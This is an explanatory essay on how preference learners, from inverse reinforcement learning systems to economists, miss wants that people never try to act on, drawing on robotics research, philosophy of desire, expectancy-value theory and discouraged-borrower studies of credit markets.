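# Wants people never tried to act on: what learning from failed attempts misses and how to recover it

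## What failed attempts tell a learner about what people want

A preference learner is a system or analyst that infers what people want from evidence about them. Examples include a film recommender and an economist estimating demand for a rural clinic. Much of the evidence is behaviour, including failed attempts, since a person who tries to get something and fails has still shown that they wanted it. Psychologists and roboticists have studied inference from failed attempts since the 1990s. But this evidence misses the things that many people want and never try to get. These unattempted wants are common under deprivation, a lasting condition in which constraints such as price, law, distance or discrimination put many ordinary goods out of reach.

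Suppose two shopkeepers each need a loan of the same size to replace a freezer. The first applies and the bank turns her down. The second never applies because she expects a refusal (economists call her a discouraged borrower). The bank's files record the date, amount and rejection of the first shopkeeper's application, so a preference learner with access to them can conclude with some confidence that she wanted credit. The second shopkeeper wants the loan just as much, but the files contain nothing about her, and a learner that has only the files cannot distinguish her from a shopkeeper who has plenty of cash and doesn't want a loan.

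A loan application can still be strong evidence that the applicant wants the loan, even if the bank refuses it. Suppose half the 1,000 shopkeepers in a town want a loan, 60 per cent of those who want one apply, and 2 per cent of the others apply anyway, perhaps to test their credit. Of the 310 applicants, 300 want the loan, or about 97 per cent. If the bank refuses for reasons unrelated to how much applicants want the loan, the expected percentage is the same among those it refuses.

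### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number attached to each situation and action. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of what somebody did to try to infer the reward that person was pursuing. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this as finding a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from behavioural cloning, in which a machine copies the actions themselves. A machine that copies a failed attempt also fails, but one that infers the demonstrator's aim may find another way to achieve it.

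In the usual method, the designer describes the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action moves a person from one state to the next. For any candidate reward, a computer can then calculate Q(s, a), the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from there on. The designer assumes that people pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. A person with a large β nearly always takes the best action, and a person with a β of zero acts at random. Multiplying the probabilities along a recorded sequence of actions gives the likelihood of the record under that candidate reward, and Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into a ranking of candidates.

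Inverse reinforcement learning never has a unique answer, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to language models, where many different rewards can likewise explain the same outputs.

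Failed attempts pose an additional problem for standard methods, which, as Brown and colleagues observe, look for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear close to optimal. If a man throws a ball at a basket and it lands a metre short, the reward that makes the throw look best is one for hitting the floor at that spot. The methods below avoid that conclusion in different ways.

### Infants, robots and labelled failures

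Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-old children an adult who tried to do something with an object and failed. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002), which repeated the experiment with replicas of the five objects, describes the procedure. In one case, the adult tried three times to hang a rubber loop on a prong, and each time the loop missed and fell to the table. The child then had 20 seconds with the object. Children who had seen only failed attempts completed the intended acts as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. In Meltzoff's second experiment, children saw either a person or a mechanical device with two pincers tug at a dumbbell-shaped toy and slip off. Those who watched the device pulled the toy apart less often. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age infer what an adult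 meant to do. Other researchers repeated the result at 18 months but found that 12-month-olds seldom completed the act.

Huang and colleagues doubted that the children were reading intentions. In one condition, a screen hid the adult's hands, and the child saw the objects only before and after. In another, the child saw the relevant parts resting against each other but no attempt. When the researchers counted everything the children did in 20 seconds, both groups had produced as many of the target acts as the group that watched failed attempts. A near miss may teach partly because it looks much like a success and shows what the objects can do. The dispute does not affect the finding that children who saw an adult handle the objects without attempting the target act seldom produced it.

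Grollman and Billard brought learning from failed attempts to robotics in *Donut as I do* (2011), and gave a fuller account in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012). They gave three reasons to keep the failures that other laboratories threw away: a failed demonstration is an example of what to avoid, it lies near what the person thinks success would look like, and the spread across several tries hints at how widely to search. Their method combines all three in one curve. An ordinary robot learner fits bell curves to the speeds a person used at each position and moves at the average speed. Grollman and Billard replaced each bell curve with a "donut", which is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrow one with the same centre. The new curve has a dip at the person's failed movement and a raised ring around it, and the ring is wider where the person's tries varied more.

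Grollman and Billard tested their approach on two tasks, flipping a foam block so that it stood on end and launching a ball from a catapult into a basket. The robot received two failed human attempts per task and no score for its own trials. On average, it stood the block up after 4.2 trials and hit the basket after 6.7. In a simulated minigolf game with up to four settings to choose, the approach generally did worse than a much simpler method, searching near the person's last attempt. Grollman and Billard attribute this to ambiguity in the data, because a cluster of tries can mean either that the person thinks success is close or that they have exhausted the area and the robot should look elsewhere.

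The larger limit for learning preferences is that the robot kept trying until it succeeded, so someone already had to know what counted as success. The robot learns only how to do something whose value was decided in advance.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) infers the reward from both successful and failed demonstrations. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which for a robot crossing a room might be progress towards the door and distance from people. Earlier methods looked for weights that would make the average features of the robot's behaviour match those of the successful demonstrations. This method adds a constraint that pushes those features away from the ones seen in demonstrations labelled as failures. In simulation and on data from a real robot, it learned faster and generalised better than the standard method,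 especially when successful demonstrations were scarce.

Anyone who feeds failure data into a method of this kind has to sort the failures by cause first, because not every failure is a mistake. A learner should avoid what a robot operator did when he bumped into a chair, but the shopkeeper whose loan application the bank refused did nothing wrong. If a designer entered her application as a negative example, the system could end up steering people away from applying for loans, because it would mistake an outside constraint for a fault in her behaviour.

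Brown and colleagues used a ranking instead of the two-way label. Their algorithm, T-REX, takes attempts roughly ordered from worst to best and trains a neural network to give better attempts a higher total reward. If attempts i and j have totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the model assigns a probability of exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)) to j being better, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the ranking. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which cannot fit any ranking. The learned reward extrapolates from how bad attempts improve on worse ones, and systems trained on it in simulated robot tasks and Atari games often scored more than twice as high as the best attempt in the data.

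### A planner that errs and backtracks

People fail more often because they did not think far enough ahead than because of the kind of error Boltzmann rationality assumes, in which a person has worked out the best route in full and sometimes steps off it by accident. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modelled this short-sighted planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent searches for a plan until it has considered a limited, random number of states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again from where it ends up.

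Sequential Inverse Plan Search uses this model to infer an agent's goal from its actions. It begins with many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal from a given list and the start of a plan. When the observer sees a new step, the algorithm extends any hypothetical plan that has run out, using the same short-sighted planner. It then raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the step well and lowers the weight of the rest. Occasionally it replaces the weakest hypotheses with new ones, including plans that branch off near the point where the old prediction went wrong. Each goal's share of the total weight is the estimated probability that the agent wants it.

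The most relevant test case is a maze with three gems behind locked doors and keys that work only once. In one run, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys, and gets permanently stuck. The algorithm identifies the blue gem as the goal as soon as the agent unlocks that door. Across ten such runs, six of them clumsy or failed, its estimates correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In a larger set of maze problems, it ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time three quarters of the way through a run. The ordinary Bayesian method managed 33 per cent, no better than guessing, though a version with advance access to the runs reached 80 per cent. On mazes that five people had played, the new algorithm scored 79 per cent.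 The human samples are small, but the gap between the methods on failed runs is large.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed 18 observers a similar maze, in which an agent opened a door towards the red gem with a key it would need later. The observers named the red gem as the goal at once, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the odds on the red gem and raised them on the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. A learner built on that model and applied to a household with few options would make the same error, mistaking what the household could afford for what it wanted.

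Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that designers should not treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. But their algorithm, like that of Alanqary and colleagues, still works from a fixed list of possible goals. If a designer builds that list from the goals people in the data were seen pursuing, it will omit any want that nobody acted on, and the algorithm will be unable to infer it.

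### Imperfect demonstrators and people who are still learning

Two papers from May 2026 further loosen the assumption of competence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can recover from several people, none of whom acts optimally. Methods that maximise likelihood tend to give high reward to whatever people do often, whether or not it serves them. Kim and colleagues instead have the designer declare an upper limit ε on each person's shortfall. For a reward r, the shortfall is the gap between the best total anyone could achieve under r and the total that this person's behaviour achieves. The learner keeps every reward under which nobody exceeds their limit.

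Adding a person can shrink the surviving set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the newcomer's ε is smaller than α divided by Z, where Z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier people visited and α is the share of the newcomer's time spent outside them. If earlier people visited ten pairs and the newcomer spends 30 per cent of her time elsewhere, an ε below 0.03 is enough. They also prove that a group of people can identify the right rewards even if none of them is close to optimal, provided that together they visit enough state-action pairs.

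Whether the method rules out a want that nobody acts on depends on the declared limits. Suppose the true reward lies entirely in having a loan, and that under the designer's model a person could have one 20 per cent of the time. Someone who never has a loan falls short by 0.2. If the designer has declared a limit of 0.05 for that person, the method rules out the true reward. Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the declared limits exclude no correct reward. To satisfy this assumption for a discouraged person, the designer would need knowledge that is not in the trajectories, either to declare a generous limit or to write the constraint into the model of what that person can do.

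*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. In its example, a person tries out film genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, while a recommender sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them. The first of the two kinds of person it studies is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can identify the best option for such a person by naming whatever they chose last, but no method can reliably recover how much they value everything else. For example, someone who likes thrillers best might happen to pick one on the first evening and stay with the genre. They would have no regret, and the record would look the same whether they would have liked comedies nearly as much or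 hated them.

The second kind follows the Boltzmann rule with estimates that become accurate over time. Here Abdel Sadek and colleagues can recover the whole set of values, up to a fixed total, by choosing the values under which the Boltzmann formula reproduces the observed frequencies. An option's estimated value is then a constant plus (1/β) times the logarithm of how often the person chose it. This works because a Boltzmann chooser tries everything sooner or later. Taken literally, the method assigns a value of minus infinity to any option the person was never observed choosing, such as the second shopkeeper's loan.

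All of this research, from Meltzoff's work with infants to the work of 2026, assumes there is a trajectory to explain, meaning a sequence of actions or states that a person produced in pursuit of something. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, for example, scores each goal by multiplying its prior probability by the likelihood of the observations given that goal. Without observations, the learner has only the prior, which is the designer's initial guess. A camera that followed the second shopkeeper all day would record a trajectory, but it would show her serving customers and sweeping the floor, and the learner would explain those actions by the wants they satisfy.

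### What it is to want something

The second shopkeeper can want the loan without trying to get it. *Desire* (2009), the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting "is trying to get", but a sign is not a definition. The survey's example is Janet, who craves a yellow mango but is not trying to get one, because she has none in the house and cannot face the trip to the shop.

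The most widely held theory accounts for Janet by treating wants as dispositions to act. In the version Michael Smith has defended, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A person can have such a disposition without acting on it, just as a glass is brittle even if nobody drops it. Janet doesn't act on hers because she wants even more to stay at home. The second shopkeeper doesn't act on hers because she believes nothing she does is likely to get her a loan, but she still wants one, because she would apply if she thought applying would work. Her low expectation of success is therefore no evidence that she lacks the desire.

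Critics argue that the dispositional theory sometimes counts a disposition as a want when it isn't one. Dennis Stampe imagined a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and who finds herself serving that way because she believes it. She is disposed to do what she thinks will produce the fault, but she doesn't want to double-fault. So as well as missing wants that people have, a preference learner may infer wants they don't have from behaviour that looks like an attempt.

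Other critics think the theory is too strict, because people seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never to have been born, or for a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. One answer is that these are wishes, not desires. The philosopher David Wall answers instead that the dispositions exist even in these cases, though reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. The shopkeeper's case is close to the committee example. If she believes the loan committee will ignore everything she submits, the first answer classes her want as a mere wish, and so excludes it by definition from the wants people never tried to act on. That would be a mistake, because the committee could in fact respond to an application and she would apply if she came to believe this, whereas no discovery could give anyone a way to avoid having been born.

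Galen Strawson went further and separated desire from action entirely. He argued that there could be creatures with no disposition to act who still felt pleasure at some things and displeasure at others, and that they would seem to have desires. Such creatures might include real people with certain neurological injuries. On this account, wanting depends on how things would feel. T. M. Scanlon proposed a different test: a person has a desire when the thought of something keeps coming back to them in a favourable light. The second shopkeeper can pass both tests without acting on what she wants.

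On each of these accounts, a person can want something without trying to get it. The choice between them matters to a preference learner mainly because it determines which evidence counts. The dispositional account is the most practical to build on because it implies a test, in which the learner changes the person's chances, or her beliefs about them, and sees whether she acts. Where no such change is possible, as with Strawson's creatures, the learner has to rely on what people report about their feelings and thoughts. A negative result can also have a troubling cause. Long deprivation may have produced an adaptive preference, one shaped by the narrow options the person had, so that she would no longer apply even if she were sure of the money.

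## When a want leads to an attempt, and what goes missing when it does not

The second shopkeeper would apply for a loan if she thought applying would work. How good her chances must look depends on how much she wants the loan and what it costs her to apply. Let V be the value to her of having the loan instead of going without, c the cost of trying, both in dollars, and p her expected chance of success. She pays c whatever the bank decides and gains V only if it approves, so an application is worth pV − c to her on average, and staying at home is worth nothing. She applies if

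p × V > c, which is the same as V > c/p.

The attempt threshold is c/p, the value a want must exceed before trying is worth its cost. Suppose the forms and a morning with the shop shut cost her $10. If she thinks she has an even chance, she applies for any loan worth more than $20 to her. If she puts her chance at one in eight, the loan has to be worth more than $80, and at one in a hundred, more than $1,000.

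The threshold depends on p only because she pays the cost even if she fails. If a broker did all the work and charged $10 only on approval, applying would be worth p(V − c), and she would apply for any loan worth more than $10, however poor her chances. Low expectations therefore put people off when they can't get back what they spend on a failed attempt, such as the bus fare to a distant clinic.

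### How psychologists and economists model the decision to try

Psychologists call theories that multiply p by V expectancy-value theories. *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior* (Atkinson, 1957) models the strength of a person's motivation to do something as motive times expectancy times incentive. Motive is a lasting disposition to seek a certain kind of satisfaction, expectancy is the subjective probability that the act will succeed, and incentive is the attractiveness of the particular goal. Motive and incentive together correspond to V. Atkinson predicted that people will choose the act they are most motivated to do, after subtracting any motivation to avoid it.

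Another of Atkinson's assumptions does not apply to most wants. He was studying achievement, and because people take more pride in a difficult success, he set the incentive at 1 − p, where p is the chance of success. Motivation then varies with p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1, 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 again when p is 0.9. But a freezer keeps milk equally cold whether the loan for it was easy or hard to get, so for wants of that kind V stays the same as p changes.

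In *From Expectancy-Value theory to Situated Expectancy-Value Theory*, Eccles and Wigfield (2020) describe Atkinson's view of value as constrained. They give a fuller account of cost that includes the effort a task takes, what a person gives up to do it, and its emotional toll, such as anxiety and the social cost of failing.

Shame and damage to a reputation need their own term, because they follow only from failed attempts. If failure brings an additional harm s, a person tries when pV > c + (1 − p)s, and the threshold for V becomes (c + (1 − p)s)/p. With c at 10 and s at 2, the threshold rises from 20 to 22 when the chance of success is one in two, and from 80 to 94 when it is one in eight. Mild embarrassment can therefore be enough to stop people with poor prospects while hardly affecting those with good ones.

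Eccles and Wigfield treat value as a net figure that includes cost, but they leave open how the parts combine. If a designer simply multiplied the chance of success, p, by value minus cost, V − c, the cost would apply only when an attempt succeeded, as with a broker who charges only on approval. Low odds would then never discourage anyone who had any chance at all, so a preference learner should keep the cost of trying separate.

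Tests of the theory, mostly on students, give only loose support for multiplying expectation by value. Eccles and Wigfield report that the interaction between the two slightly but reliably improves predictions of achievement. In some studies, students' choice of tasks depended more on how much they valued the tasks than on how good they thought they were at them. These results may understate the role of p in deprivation, because a fall in p matters less when p is high. With a cost of 10, a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 20 to 25, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 50 to 100. Researchers who study pupils choosing between school subjects will see little of the larger effect if most pupils can expect to pass either one.

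The rule also assumes that the person has thought of trying. *Motivation, Achievement, and Situated Expectancy–Value Theory* (Eccles, Wigfield and colleagues, 2027) argues that people learn from their culture, family and schooling which activities are options for them. For example, someone is very unlikely to decide to become a rugby player if nobody around them plays rugby. Such a person makes no attempt and has never estimated the odds of success.

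Economists reached the same threshold by studying small firms. *A Theory of Discouraged Borrowers* (Kon and Storey, 2003) studies people like the second shopkeeper, but counts only those who are good credit risks. In its basic model, borrowers know they are creditworthy, but banks sometimes misjudge them. *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets* (Ladeira, 2023) works from Kon and Storey's extended model, in which banks make no errors but borrowers are unsure of their own creditworthiness. In both models, a good borrower has reason to fear rejection and bears the cost of applying whatever the outcome. That cost includes time, money and the discomfort of sharing personal information. In the extended model, the effective cost of applying is this cost, c, divided by the borrower's believed chance of approval, p, which gives the attempt threshold c/p.

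In Kon and Storey's model, borrowers who don't apply to the bank can use a moneylender, and discouragement depends partly on the difference between the two interest rates. Suppose a shopkeeper needs $1,000 for a year to buy a freezer, and the bank charges 10 per cent while the moneylender charges 30. The bank loan would save her $200, so her V for it is 200, however badly she needs the freezer. If applying costs $50, she won't apply if she thinks her chance of approval is below one in four. Her decision depends on how much better the bank loan is than her next best option, so even a correct estimate of V can understate how much she wants the freezer.

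The model predicts that more people will apply when applying gets cheaper, and that more of the creditworthy will apply when banks get better at recognising them. Ladeira cites studies of firms that support both predictions. Kon and Storey also show that discouragement is greatest when banks have some, but not perfect, information about applicants. A bank with perfect information would never refuse a good borrower, so good borrowers would have no reason to fear rejection.

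Kon and Storey's definition covers only borrowers who are wrong to expect a refusal. A preference learner needs a wider definition, because a bad credit risk can want a loan just as much as a good one. Both kinds appear to be common among discouraged borrowers. Han, Fraser and Storey (2009), in *Are good or bad borrowers discouraged from applying for loans?*, found that riskier small businesses in the United States were more likely to be discouraged, and suggested that discouragement is an efficient form of self-rationing. It leaves the wants of risky borrowers out of the record, though it may be efficient for the credit market. Ladeira used a survey of US household heads from 2014 to early 2020 to estimate that 44 per cent of discouraged borrowers would have got a credit card if they had applied. An earlier study by Tullio Jappelli, using data from 1983, found that lenders would have refused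 most discouraged borrowers.

Mistaken pessimism can last because someone who never applies doesn't find out they were wrong. Discouraged borrowers in Ladeira's data were more likely than applicants to have out-of-date information about their credit scores. Ladeira suggests that some wrongly believe checking a score lowers it, which would give them a reason not to check.

### Two groups with the same wants

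Two hypothetical groups of 100 people have identical wants. In each group, V is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and trying costs 10. People in group A have a 0.5 chance of success, people in group B have a 0.125 chance, and everyone knows their own chance.

The threshold in A is 10/0.5, or 20, so 80 people try and 40 of them fail. The threshold in B is 10/0.125, or 80, so only 20 people try, and on average 17.5 of them fail. If a learner measures unmet want by counting failures, its estimate for A will be more than twice its estimate for B.

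In fact, more people go without in B than in A. In each group, 80 people have a V above 20, meaning that they want the thing enough to try for it at even odds. In A, 40 of them succeed and 40 go without. In B, 2.5 succeed and 77.5 go without. Any other cut-off below 100 changes the numbers, but more people still go without in B.

The number of failures for any chance of success p is the number of people who try multiplied by the share who fail:

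(100 − 10/p) × (1 − p) = 110 − 100p − 10/p.

As success gets harder, the number of failures at first rises, because a larger share of those who try fail. It peaks at a p of about 0.32, where p² = 0.1, and then falls as people stop trying. At p = 0.1 the threshold reaches 100, so nobody tries and there are no failures.

| Chance of success | Attempt threshold | People who try | People who fail | People with V above 20 who go without |
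|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 17.5 | 16 |
| 0.5 (group A) | 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.32 | 31.25 | 68.75 | 46.75 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 0.125 (group B) | 80 | 20 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Each number of failures below the peak occurs at two different chances of success. Group B has 17.5 failures, and so does a group with a 0.8 chance, where most people get what they want. An auditor who sees only the number of failures cannot tell these groups apart. The exact figures depend on the even spread of V, but the rise and fall do not, because there are no failures when success is certain or when the threshold is higher than anyone's V.

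Comparing failures with successes helps only if people judge their chances correctly. Suppose members of group B believe their chance of success is 0.125 when it is really 0.5. Twenty people still try, but now ten succeed and ten fail. The success rate is the same as in group A, so an auditor who checks only that rate will find nothing wrong. If everyone in B knew their true chance, 80 would try and 40 would succeed.

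### What a learner can infer when someone does not try

In group A, anyone who does not try has a V below 20. A learner given the cost and the odds can therefore infer that the person doesn't want the thing very much.

In group B, not trying means only that V is below 80. Before a learner sees whether a member of B tries, the probability that the person's V exceeds 20 is 0.80. Among those who don't try, V is spread evenly from 0 to 80, and three quarters of that range is above 20, so the probability falls only to 0.75. The average V among people who don't try is 10 in A and 40 in B.

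Real people do not switch from inaction to action exactly at the threshold, and the Boltzmann rule allows for this. It gives the probability of trying as 1/(1 + exp(−β(pV − c))), which rises smoothly as V increases. With β = 0.2, someone in group A tries 98 per cent of the time if their V is 60 and 12 per cent if it is 0, so inaction is about 49 times as likely from the person who wants nothing. In group B, someone with a V of 60 tries only 38 per cent of the time. Inaction is then just 1.4 times as likely from the person who wants nothing, so it is still weak evidence that a person does not want something.

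Both calculations need figures for p and c. The learner cannot get these from inaction alone, because a low V, a low p or a high c can each make pV smaller than c.

### Three errors

The average V across all 100 people is 50 in both groups, but among those who tried it is 60 in A and 90 in B. A learner that studies only those who tried will wrongly conclude that people in B want the thing more. A lender that surveyed only its applicants would make the same mistake.

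A learner can also include the people who did not try but treat their inaction as indifference. If it gives each of them a V of zero, the average comes out at 48 in A, close to the truth, and 18 in B. This assumption works fairly well for people with good prospects, so a designer who tests the system only on them may never notice the problem.

The remaining error is to assume that people had options they lacked, which can distort what a learner infers even from people who acted. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper and larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

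The mistake arises in the Boltzmann formula, which divides the weight of the chosen option by the total weight of all the options the person could have chosen. Suppose a woman borrows from a moneylender because there is no bank within reach. A learner with β = 1 considers two hypotheses equally likely: that she values a bank loan 2 units more than the moneylender's, or 2 units less. If it wrongly counts both loans as available, the probability of her choice is 0.12 under the first hypothesis and 0.88 under the second. After one loan, the learner assigns a probability of 88 per cent to her preferring the moneylender, and this rises to more than 99 per cent after three, even if she would rather use a bank. If it counted only the moneylender's loan as available, the probability of her choice would be 1 under both hypotheses, and it would learn nothing about her preference however often she borrowed.

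Freedman and colleagues tested several versions of this error in simulation. A simulated person chose a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred from the choice how the person felt about lava and about long routes. They varied which routes were open to the person and which routes the robot believed were open. They then measured regret, meaning how much worse the robot did, judged by the person's true preferences, than it would have done if it had known the real options.

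In the cases closest to deprivation, the best route was on the robot's list but not open to the person. Mean regret was 0.228 when the list also included everything the person could do. When the list left out some of the person's options, mean regret was 2.059 and the worst case reached 24.7. The median was zero in every condition, so the error did not make the robot do worse at least half the time, and the high average comes from a few cases with very high regret.

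In one of those cases, the person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot had left the other bad route off its list and wrongly believed that shorter routes with less lava were available. The person seemed to have chosen the worst route, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible. Something similar could happen to a family that borrows from a moneylender to avoid taking a child out of school. If the designer lists only a bank loan, a credit card and the moneylender, the family appears to have picked the worst option, and the learner may conclude that the family likes paying high interest. A designer who has never been poor could easily fail to list taking the child out of school as an option.

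Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. A longer list is more likely to include the bad options that people turned down, which guards against inferring the opposite of the truth. It does not help with the missing bank, because including an unavailable bank is itself the error. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the harm from assuming too many or too few options averages out to zero. The proof assumes the person would make the same choice from either list, but someone who would take the bank loan if she could get it would not.

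A person can also lack an option because it never occurred to her. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked one that avoided the lava entirely. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected that route, and its regret was 0.666. These experiments used small artificial worlds, and most drew the available options at random, so the figures don't show how large the error would be in a real population. The cause of the error, however, does not depend on the lava or the grid.

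### The missing wages of people without jobs

Economists had a similar problem in the 1970s when they tried to estimate what employers would pay women, because they could observe wages only for women who had jobs. Reuben Gronau and H. Gregg Lewis recognised that these women were not a random sample, since a woman takes a job only if it pays at least her reservation wage, the lowest wage she would accept. Like an attempt threshold, the reservation wage keeps people whose offers fall below it out of the data.

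James Heckman showed in 1976 that this kind of selection can make unrelated things look related. Suppose having children affects whether a woman works but not the wages employers offer her. A study of working women may still find that mothers earn less, and researchers could mistake the difference for discrimination. The chance of success has a similar effect in the two groups above. It doesn't change what people want, but the average V among those who try is 60 where the chance is 0.5 and 90 where it is 0.125.

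Heckman's remedy is to model both the outcome and how people get into the sample. The researcher estimates each person's probability of being in the sample, uses it to calculate how far selection is likely to have shifted the average, and adjusts for that. Heckman assumed that the unmeasured influences on selection and on the outcome follow a normal distribution, but the example uses an even spread to simplify the arithmetic. If V is spread evenly from 0 to 100, people above a threshold t have an average V of 50 + t/2. In A, 80 per cent of people try, so t is 20 and the correction lowers the average from 60 to 50. In B, 20 per cent try, so t is 80 and the correction lowers the average from 90 to 50, which is the true average in both groups.

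The correction works because it assumes an even spread, but nothing in the data from group B confirms that assumption. If the 80 people who did not try all had a V of zero, the same 20 people would try, so the data would be identical, but the true average would be 18. If those 80 people all had Vs just under 80, the average would be nearly 82. For group A, the same calculation gives a range of only 48 to 52, because few people are missing and all of them have low Vs. The range for B also assumes that the learner knows the V of everyone who tries. Economists can see the wages of women who work, whereas a preference learner often sees only that someone tried.

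A researcher who wants to narrow the range without guessing at the distribution needs something that changes who tries without changing what they want. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Honoré and Hu (2020), in *Selection Without Exclusion*, describe it as well understood that the classical selection models are not "semiparametrically identified" without one. This means the data do not determine a single answer unless the researcher assumes a particular shape for the distribution. The researcher can still calculate upper and lower bounds, but these can be far apart.

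Suppose a lottery halves the cost of trying for some members of group B, from 10 to 5, which lowers their threshold from 80 to 40. The share of lottery winners who try will rise from 20 to 60 per cent if wants are evenly spread, but will stay at 20 per cent if the people who had stayed away want nothing. Without the lottery, the researcher could not tell these two cases apart. If the share rose to 60 per cent, the researcher would learn that 40 per cent of the group have Vs between 40 and 80, and the range for the average would narrow from between 18 and 82 to between 34 and 66. The people who still do not try could have any V below 40, and the researcher would have to cut the cost further to learn about them.

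A lottery is suitable because winning a discount gives nobody a reason to want the loan more. If loan officers visited people's homes to promote borrowing, the visits might persuade some people to apply, and the researcher could not tell new wants from old ones. Distance from a bank is less suitable than a lottery. People who live nearby can apply with less travel, but shops near banks are often in busy towns, where owners may have more use for credit. The chance of success would be ideal if it had no effect on what people want, as in the two groups. That is harder to assume outside the example, because people who have had poor chances for years may come to want less.

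## Finding where people have stopped trying

Before a preference learner can recover unattempted wants, someone has to decide where to look for them. In any dataset, there are many things a person made no recorded attempt to get, usually because the person doesn't want them. According to the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 40 per cent of small US firms did not apply for finance in the previous 12 months, and 63 per cent of those firms did not need it. An auditor who picked one of these non-applicants at random would find some other reason 37 per cent of the time. The odds are worse with consumers. The New York Fed's *Consumers Report Higher Credit Rejection Rates, Expect Fewer Credit Applications* (2024) found that 57.9 per cent of people did not apply for credit in 2024, and that 6.0 per cent of the whole sample, or about one in ten non-applicants, needed credit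 but expected a refusal.

An auditor can narrow the search by checking whether attempts become rarer as the expected chance of success falls, whether attempts and failures are both rare, whether the people who do try are unusually determined, and whether people's beliefs about their chances are wrong or out of date. Consumer credit is a good place to try these checks because the New York Fed has been surveying Americans since 2013 about the loans they did and didn't apply for.

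### The question that identifies discouraged borrowers

Every February, June and October, the New York Fed asks a panel of household heads about their applications for credit. According to Ladeira, it also asks why people did not apply in the past 12 months and why they don't expect to apply in the next 12. The possible answers closely match the terms of the attempt threshold, with V as the value of the loan, c as the cost of applying and p as the expected chance of success.

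| Reason for not applying | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Does not need a loan | V is low |
| Applying takes too much time | c is high |
| Does not know how to apply | c is high, because the person would have to find out first |
| Interest rates are too high | V is low for a loan at that price, though the need may be great |
| Expects a rejection | p is low |

Only people who give the last answer count as discouraged. It is the most common answer among people who want credit but don't apply. About a quarter of these non-applicants say rates are too high, and Ladeira excludes them because the survey doesn't record what rates they expected. An auditor looking for wants that people never acted on should include them, since price is a constraint too.

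The New York Fed put the discouraged share at 6.4 per cent in 2019, 5.2 per cent in 2023 and 6.0 per cent in 2024. *Americans see growing risk they'll get turned down for loans* (Tanzi, 2025) reports that it rose to 8.5 per cent in February 2025, the highest since the survey began. EMARKETER's *Rejection rates for new credit access tick upward* gives 7.2 per cent for June 2025 and 8 per cent for October. The New York Fed's summary of its June 2026 survey, *SCE Credit Access Survey*, lists application and rejection rates but no discouraged share.

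The fall to 7.2 per cent and the rise to 8 per cent could both be due to chance. Ladeira's data contain about 1,100 responses per survey, so a share of 8.5 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 1.6 percentage points either way.

The definition of discouragement makes a larger difference. Ladeira counts anyone who held back from at least one type of credit for fear of rejection, and finds that between 13 and 18 per cent of US households were discouraged in 2019, depending on the survey. The New York Fed reported 6.4 per cent from one of the same surveys, which it runs itself. The gap is probably due to the many people who apply for one kind of credit and give up on another. If an auditor counts people, a woman who got a car loan but never dared ask for a credit card looks like an active borrower, and her unattempted want is missed. Counting each combination of a person and a thing they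 might want is a safer way to search a dataset because it would include her want for a card.

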